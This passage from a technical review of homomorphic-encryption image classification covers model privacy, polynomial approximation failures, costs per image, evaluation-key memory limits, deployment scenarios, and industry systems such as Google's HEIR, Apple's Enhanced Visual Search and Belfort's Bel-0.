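Some of the other proving figures are estimates. A ResNet would be far harder to prove than these networks, which have a multiplicative depth of two, need no bootstrapping, and use ciphertexts about 80 times smaller than the largest ones in MPCNN's ResNet-20.

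The proof must also keep the weights secret, or the company will not use it. Cascudo and colleagues expect that standard techniques can add this protection, but they have not added it. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025) announced one system with this protection, ZHE, which its designers implemented for CKKS and BGV.

### What the customer can learn about the model

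Ao and Boddeti write that the customer cannot learn the architecture or weights of the company's model. Chielle and colleagues promise confidentiality only for the input. They say that a customer who sees the scores learns as much about the model as a user of an ordinary online classifier does.

The server never sends its weights, as Ao and Boddeti say, but neither does an unencrypted service. Chielle and colleagues describe more accurately what the encryption guarantees. Encryption does not stop a customer from sending many pictures and training a copy of the model on the scores (*model extraction*), or from testing whether a particular picture was in the training data (*membership inference*).

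Encryption may make attacks that query the model harder to stop. A company running an ordinary classifier can watch for suspicious pictures or return only the top label. An encrypted service cannot inspect the pictures, and finding the highest encrypted score would require slow, approximate comparisons. Slow inference gives some protection, since 10,000 queries at 45 seconds per image take more than five days.

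The claim about the architecture is even weaker. The customer's phone has to create a key for each rotation distance the network uses and choose parameters with enough levels. The keys, the parameters and the response time all give clues about the layers and their packing.

The returned ciphertext can also carry information beyond the scores. Its error depends on the operations and weights that produced it, and the customer can examine that error with their key. Preventing this leak requires a further property called *circuit privacy*, which the server can obtain by adding its own noise before returning the result. Cascudo and colleagues cite recent methods that do this with less overhead for CKKS.

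### Same accuracy, different answers

A polynomial network can match the original network's accuracy and still give different answers. AutoFHE's ResNet-32 with eight bootstraps misclassifies 6.84% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 6.54% for the ReLU network it came from. Depending on how much these errors overlap, the two networks could give different labels on anywhere from 0.3% to 13.4% of the images, and the accuracy figures alone don't show where in that range the true rate falls. The precise ReLU chain is a safer choice for a company that wants its encrypted service to behave like its existing one, since the first encrypted ResNet-20 gave the same label as its original on more than 98% of the images tested.

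Pictures that push a value outside a polynomial's fitted range cause a more serious failure. In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens when the designer estimates the ranges from sample images, as Ao and Boddeti do. They ran small networks with polynomial approximations of GELU on new images of the same kind. They also searched for slight rotations, shifts and noise that would push a value out of range while leaving the picture recognizable.

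| Network trained on | Tested on | Out of range, unaltered | Out of range, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | USPS digits | 5.18% | 12.30% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | CIFAR-10.1 | 0% | 0.10% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | CIFAR-10.1 | 0% | 46.70% |

The USPS result is the most worrying for an ordinary service because the images are handwritten digits from a different collection, and nobody had tampered with them. When the team ran some of the failing digits under encryption, every one produced an arithmetic error. The 46.7% figure comes from a deliberate search for failures, so it does not predict how often a customer's photograph would fail.

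The server cannot detect such a failure because the result is encrypted. The phone may detect absurdly large scores, but if it automatically resent the request, it would give a dishonest server the kind of signal that reaction attacks use.

Ebel and colleagues double the sampled ranges as a precaution, but Kern and colleagues argue that such margins cannot rule out every failure. Kern and colleagues calculate ranges that no permitted input can exceed and fit a separate polynomial for each neuron. This removed all the failures in the table. The proven ranges are wider, so the polynomials need a higher degree. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell from 77.28% to 65.20% with degree 119 and to 75.13% with degree 247. The higher degree lengthened the encrypted run from 167 to 191 seconds.

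The method also proves a limit on how far the polynomial network's scores can differ from the original's. For the MNIST network, that limit is 0.0003 with GELU but 2.93 with ReLU, which is harder to approximate. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, it is 18.64, while the scores range only from about −15 to 20. The calculation therefore rules out a breakdown in the arithmetic but does not guarantee that the two networks choose the same label.

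Kern and colleagues did not test a ResNet or VGG. They expect the proven ranges to become too loose in deeper networks, which would reduce accuracy, and their method does not yet handle bootstrapping. It also does not address ordinary adversarial images, which make a network assign the wrong label while every value stays within its range. Encryption does not prevent these errors, because the server computes the same wrong label as it would from the unencrypted image.

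## When is it practical to deploy?

Encrypted image classification is practical today for a service with a few customers who can wait seconds for small images, or minutes to hours for large ones. It is not practical for live video or for a service with millions of users. Cost, memory and the size of the evaluation keys limit deployment as much as speed does.

### The price of one image

Ao and Boddeti ran their batches on an r5.24xlarge, a machine that Amazon rents out with 96 processor threads and 768 GiB of memory. Holori's *AWS r5.24xlarge Price*, a page from a price tracker, put it at $6.048 an hour on 30 August 2026. AutoFHE's fastest ResNet-20 occupies the machine for 1.19 hours per 96 images, so one image costs

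1.19 × $6.048 / 96 ≈ $0.075.

MPCNN takes 2.63 hours to process the same batch, which costs 16.6 cents per image. A three-year commitment lowers the hourly price to $2.613 and the two costs per image to 3.2 and 7.2 cents.

The same sum for the whole trade-off front on CIFAR-10 gives the price of accuracy.

| Design | Accuracy | Cost per image | Cost of each additional correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
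| VGG-11, AutoFHE, 1 bootstrap | 86.78% | 2.7 cents | |
| VGG-11, AESPA, 2 bootstraps | 88.97% | 3.7 cents | $0.48 |
| VGG-11, AutoFHE, 4 bootstraps | 90.69% | 5.0 cents | $0.78 |
| ResNet-20, AutoFHE, 5 bootstraps | 91.96% | 7.5 cents | $1.95 |
| ResNet-32, AutoFHE, 8 bootstraps | 93.16% | 12.0 cents | $3.74 |
| ResNet-32, AutoFHE, 19 bootstraps | 93.56% | 21.2 cents | $23 |
| ResNet-44, AutoFHE, 22 bootstraps | 93.65% | 27.6 cents | $71 |

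Classifying 100 images with the eight-bootstrap ResNet-32 costs $4.49 more than with the ResNet-20 and yields 1.2 more correct labels, or $3.74 per additional correct label. If a wrong label causes $5 of damage, the provider should upgrade to this ResNet-32 but no further.

These prices assume the machine is always full. Chielle and colleagues measured 1,173 seconds for a single image, and renting an r5.24xlarge for that long would cost about $2. Keeping the machine on all day costs $145, so a service that receives 100 images a day pays $1.45 for each.

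GPUs are probably cheaper as well as faster. *HyPHEN*'s GPU version classifies an image in 1.4 seconds, so the GPU would have to cost $193 an hour to match AutoFHE's 7.5 cents per image. This comparison also assumes a steady supply of images and leaves out the time to load each customer's keys.

### A set of keys for every user

Latency tables usually leave out the evaluation keys. The largest of Google's HEIR demonstrations needs about 40 GiB of them per user, according to Kun. Uploading them takes almost an hour at 100 megabits per second and nearly five hours at 20.

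Storing the keys for a million users would cost the provider just over a million dollars, or only about a dollar per user, before any backups. The keys would take up 43 petabytes, which would fill about 2,150 drives of 20 terabytes each, at Kun's price of $500 per drive. Kun estimates that 512 of these drives would be enough, but they would hold only about 10 petabytes.

Memory is the harder limit. The server has to load a user's keys before it can classify that user's image, and Kun estimates that moving 40 GiB from disk to a GPU takes hundreds of milliseconds. The fastest ResNet-20 runs take about as long. While one user's keys fill a GPU's memory, it cannot serve anyone else.

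AutoFHE gives each image its own thread, so the 96 images in a batch could in principle come from 96 customers. But Min and Lee counted 29 gigabytes of keys for MPCNN's convolutions alone. If AutoFHE needs about as many, 96 customers' keys would take up 2.8 terabytes, more than three times the machine's memory. The price of 7.5 cents therefore applies to a batch from one customer or a few.

Most of the key material supports bootstrapping, so Kun suggests that an application without bootstraps might need only 1 GiB of keys per user, and that a large GPU could then hold the keys of about 50 users. But keys are only part of the memory, and the bootstrap-free ResNet-20 by Chielle and colleagues still needs well over 100 gigabytes. Kun also doesn't expect the keys to shrink soon, because newer schemes with lower latency tend to need larger keys.

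### ResNet-20 on a laptop

A provider can save a great deal of memory by using fewer rotation keys. Rovida and Leporati, in *Encrypted Image Classification with Low Memory Footprint using Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, give the approximate size of one rotation key as

2 · ℓ · d · N · (1 + 1/d),

where ℓ is the number of levels, N is the ring degree and d is the number of pieces into which the server splits a ciphertext during key conversion. (They give the unit as bits, but the formula counts coefficients, which usually take up 64 bits each.) With 27 levels, three pieces and a ring degree of 65,536, a key has about 14 million coefficients and takes up 113 megabytes.

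A convolution in the last stage of ResNet-20 has 64 channels. Earlier designs of this type needed 72 keys for it, eight to line up neighbouring pixels and 64 to line up the channels, or about 8 gigabytes. Rovida and Leporati need five keys:

1. Four keys move the image by one pixel to the left or right, or by one row up or down. To reach a diagonal neighbour, the server moves the image by a row and then by a pixel. It still performs only eight rotations, because it can reuse the versions it has already moved up and down.
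2. The fifth key moves the data by one whole channel. The server keeps a running total, which it rotates by one channel before adding the next set of products. Every rotation covers the same distance, so one key is enough for all 64 channels.

Bootstrapping and shrinking the image require more keys. The program loads them when a stage of the network begins and deletes them when it no longer needs them.

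The team ran ResNet-20 on 1,000 encrypted CIFAR-10 images, using a laptop with an Apple M1 Pro processor and 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Degree of the ReLU polynomial | Memory | Time per image | Same label as the unencrypted network | Stated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 11.6 GB | 260 s | 931 of 1,000 | 86.12% |
| 59, with a larger scaling factor | 13.6 GB | 291 s | 945 of 1,000 | 87.97% |
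| 119 | 12.5 GB | 285 s | 978 of 1,000 | 90.75% |
| 200 | 15.2 GB | 336 s | 986 of 1,000 | 91.67% |

The paper's abstract lists 91.67% accuracy in less than five minutes, but the run with that accuracy took 5.6 minutes. The accuracies also appear to have been calculated without counting correct labels. Each one equals the unencrypted network's 92.60% accuracy multiplied by the rounded share of labels that matched that network's, for example 0.99 × 92.60% = 91.67%. If every label that changed under encryption in the best run were a new mistake, its accuracy would be only slightly lower, at about 91.2%.

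Security is a more serious concern. The secret key has only 64 nonzero coefficients and the modulus is about 1,750 bits. These settings resemble those of the four-hour ResNet-20 of 2021, which fell well short of 128-bit security.

### VGG-16 in 42 gigabytes

Njungle and colleagues apply similar methods to other networks in FHEON, which needs 20.4 gigabytes of memory for ResNet-20, 25.6 for ResNet-34, 39.6 for VGG-11 and 42.3 for VGG-16. On the same desktop computer, Orion used 119 gigabytes for ResNet-20.

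A VGG's large fully connected layers would normally require many rotation keys. The server computes the outputs one by one and has to move each into its own slot, so a layer with 1,024 outputs would need 1,024 different rotations, each with its own key. FHEON first arranges the outputs in groups of r and then moves each group as a whole, which takes 1,024/r + r keys, or 64 keys with groups of 32.

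FHEON can load all keys and weights in advance, which is faster, or fetch them during the run, which saves memory. The ResNet and VGG runs fetched their keys and used FHEON's reduced security settings. Doubling the ring degree to reach 128-bit security would double the size of every polynomial, so a secure VGG-16 might need 80 gigabytes of memory or more. A provider could still easily rent a machine with that much memory.

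### Whose pictures can share a ciphertext?

Batching many images in one ciphertext works only if they are all encrypted under the same key. Two customers could share a key, but then each could decrypt the other's image.

A consumer service gets little from this kind of batching because most users send one photograph at a time. A hospital, by contrast, can encrypt all its patients' scans under one key. Trusting the hospital to guard that key requires little more trust than patients already place in it to guard their scans. The hospital also uploads its evaluation keys only once for thousands of pictures, so even an hour-long upload adds little time per picture.

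### Overnight, within a minute, or live

**Overnight screening** suits encrypted classification best. A hospital sends the day's scans in the evening and reads the results in the morning, so the wait for a single scan doesn't matter as long as the whole batch is done by then. At the speeds researchers have measured, a 12-hour night would be enough to classify the following numbers of images.

| Design | Picture size | Measured time | Pictures per night |
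|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, batched FHEON, 32 threads | 32 × 32 | 76 min for 512 | 4,608 |
| ResNet-50, NeuJeans | ImageNet size | 56 s | 771 |
| ResNet-50, Baruch and colleagues, GPU and CPU | 224 × 224 | 31 min | 23 |
| ResNet-50, Maloney and colleagues, 64 cores | 256 × 256 | 3.6 h | 3 |

Few scans would be useful at 32 by 32 pixels, so only the lower three rows are relevant. At NeuJeans's speed, one system could process the several hundred scans a hospital takes each day. NeuJeans's 74.1% accuracy was measured on ImageNet's thousand classes of everyday objects, so it doesn't show how well the system would classify tumours. The hospital or the provider would have to train a polynomial network on scans and test it under encryption before anyone relied on it.

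A reply within a minute is possible for small images. *HyPHEN* took 37.6 seconds to run ResNet-20 on 64 processor threads. Uploading a 32-megabyte ciphertext at 20 megabits per second adds 13 seconds, although a phone can send a smaller one. That leaves about nine seconds, so a second customer who arrives at the same moment would wait more than a minute. A GPU run of 1.4 seconds leaves the provider time to handle a queue. AutoFHE's 45 seconds per image is an amortized figure, so it doesn't show that a single reply would arrive within a minute.

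There is less evidence for large photographs. NeuJeans takes 56 seconds, which leaves almost no time for encryption and transfer. *HyPHEN* runs ResNet-18 in 14.7 seconds but doesn't report its accuracy. No measured VGG run is fast enough for a provider to rely on. The fastest, Orion's VGG-16 on a single thread, took almost ten minutes to classify a CIFAR image.

**Live video** is impractical. At 25 frames per second, the server has 40 milliseconds per frame. *DuetFHE*, the fastest measured design, classifies two CIFAR-sized pictures in 0.65 seconds, or about three frames per second. Nine GPUs running it could keep up if they took turns, but each answer would arrive more than half a second after its frame, even without network delay. At 224 by 224 pixels and *HyPHEN*'s speed, one camera would need 368 GPUs, and each answer would arrive 15 seconds after its frame.

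### When the phone can do the work itself

If the provider is willing to give out the weights, running the model on the device is better than encrypted inference. ResNet-20 has about 269,000 weights, which take up roughly a megabyte. A phone can download them quickly and classify a photograph in milliseconds, using the original ReLU and without sending the picture anywhere. A 40 GiB set of evaluation keys for encrypted inference is about 40,000 times as large as the network.

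If a model can run on the user's device, encryption is worth considering only if the weights must stay secret as well as the images. A competitor could copy a model that the provider ships to phones. Kun adds that an attacker with a copy of a fingerprint or face recognition model could practise deceiving it without limit. Large models may not fit on the device, which is another reason to consider encryption, but they are also the slowest to run under encryption.

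Kun looks for three further conditions before recommending homomorphic encryption. A model of the size common around 2020 should be able to do the task, as is still true of much image recognition. There should not be many simultaneous users, because of the keys. And the server should not need the decrypted result. A face-recognition door lock fails this last condition because the server can't decrypt the result. The user's device could decrypt it and report it to the server, but a dishonest user would report a match regardless. To prevent that, the device would have to prove that it had decrypted the result correctly without revealing the key, which takes extra time.

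Kun thinks remote diagnosis of factory machines would meet the conditions, with the manufacturer wanting to protect its model and the factory its production figures. Another such use is identifying employees by face or fingerprint when they join a company or lose a badge, which happens rarely enough that a delay is tolerable. A third is business reports. Kun recalls a practitioner saying that, for monthly reports, it wouldn't matter if the HE computation took a week.

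### What companies run and show

Google's HEIR compiler converts a trained model into a program that runs on encrypted inputs. *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026), the official announcement of HEIR, presents four examples and says that the cost of the technology is falling rapidly. Kun's companion article gives the examples' running times on one processor thread.

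| Example | Time |
|---|---|
| Credit card fraud detector, three layers | 2 s |
| Detector of unusual network traffic | 30 s |
| Recommendation model | 5 min |
| Detector of spoken trigger words, ten-layer convolutional network | 20 min |

The convolutional network is the closest of these to a VGG and by far the slowest, though Kun knows of several fixes that would speed it up. The larger examples need 60 to 90 GiB of memory. Colleagues who connected HEIR to a GPU told Kun that they had cut the recommendation model's running time to about half a second. The conversion is not yet automatic, because the model's owner has to mark which inputs are secret and state the range of inputs for each activation.

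The chip company Niobium (2026) demonstrates an encrypted image classifier in its cloud service. As in the ResNet experiments, the customer encrypts the image and the server returns an encrypted label, but the images are MNIST's handwritten digits and the network has no convolutions.

Apple has gone furthest in putting the technology into everyday use, by encrypting much less of the work. Its Enhanced Visual Search lets people find photographs of landmarks in their own libraries. Apple describes the process as follows:

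1. A model on the phone looks for a part of the photograph that may show a landmark and condenses it into a list of numbers.
2. The phone rounds these numbers to eight bits, encrypts them under a key that stays on the device, and sends them to Apple.
3. The server compares the encrypted list with those of known landmarks and returns encrypted similarity scores.
4. The phone decrypts the scores, and a second small model picks the best match.

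Apple's server never runs a deep network. Its comparison needs little more than multiplication and addition, so Apple can use BFV, an exact scheme. Apple also divides its database into sections and searches only the relevant one. The phone has to send its choice of section unencrypted, which could reveal something about the photograph. To limit this, the phone also sends fake requests, and another company's relay hides its network address. According to *Scalable Private Search with Wally*, which describes the search method, the system can process eight million queries in 117 minutes, or more than 1,100 a second. By comparison, the fastest encrypted ResNet-20 handles about three pictures a second on a GPU.

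At the other extreme, Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, entirely on encrypted text. The company Belfort released it on 30 November 2026. De Poorter (2026) reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that it processes about two tokens (words or parts of words) per second on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. As recently as August, Kun described the best encrypted language models as taking seconds per token. Bel-0 has about 30,000 times as many parameters as ResNet-20, so the size of an image classifier is no longer a fundamental obstacle for a provider with enough GPUs. But the eight GPUs together serve only one user at a time.

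### Who holds the key

The public preview of Bel-0 is also a warning to providers, because all its users share one secret key. Belfort has published the seed, the starting value from which anyone can generate that key, so anyone who obtains a ciphertext can decrypt it. Belfort receives all of them. For this preview, Belfort's *Current limitations* contradicts De Poorter's statement that only the user holds the key to read the answer.

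Belfort uses a single shared key because Bel-0 needs about 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys for every secret key, and sharing one lets Belfort store one set instead of one per visitor. Belfort is open about the shared key and says that testers have already used the system with their own keys. Later versions are meant to create a key on each user's device. The preview's start page is less clear, because Belfort invites visitors there to "Ask anything. Even what you'd never tell the cloud" but also tells them not to submit real sensitive data.

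If users share their secret key with the provider, the provider can read their pictures, even though the encrypted ResNet has the same accuracy, latency and 128-bit security estimate as one with a private key. Benchmarks can't reveal this, so a customer has to ask who generates the secret key, where it is stored and who else can obtain it.

Test software makes this kind of mistake easy. Kun's fraud detection example creates the keys, encrypts the input, runs the network and decrypts the result in a single program on one computer. HEIR can also add a debugging function that decrypts intermediate values to find errors, which requires the program to have the secret key. Both are reasonable in a laboratory, but before offering a service, the provider has to split the program in two and make sure the server's half never receives the key.

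A key that stays on the device is only as safe as the software that uses it. That software usually comes from the provider, and it sees the picture before encryption. A dishonest provider could release an update that copies the key. This is easier with a web page, because the browser may load new code at every visit. A hospital can avoid the problem by generating its keys and encrypting its scans with an open-source library that its own staff have checked, and sending the provider only ciphertexts and evaluation keys.
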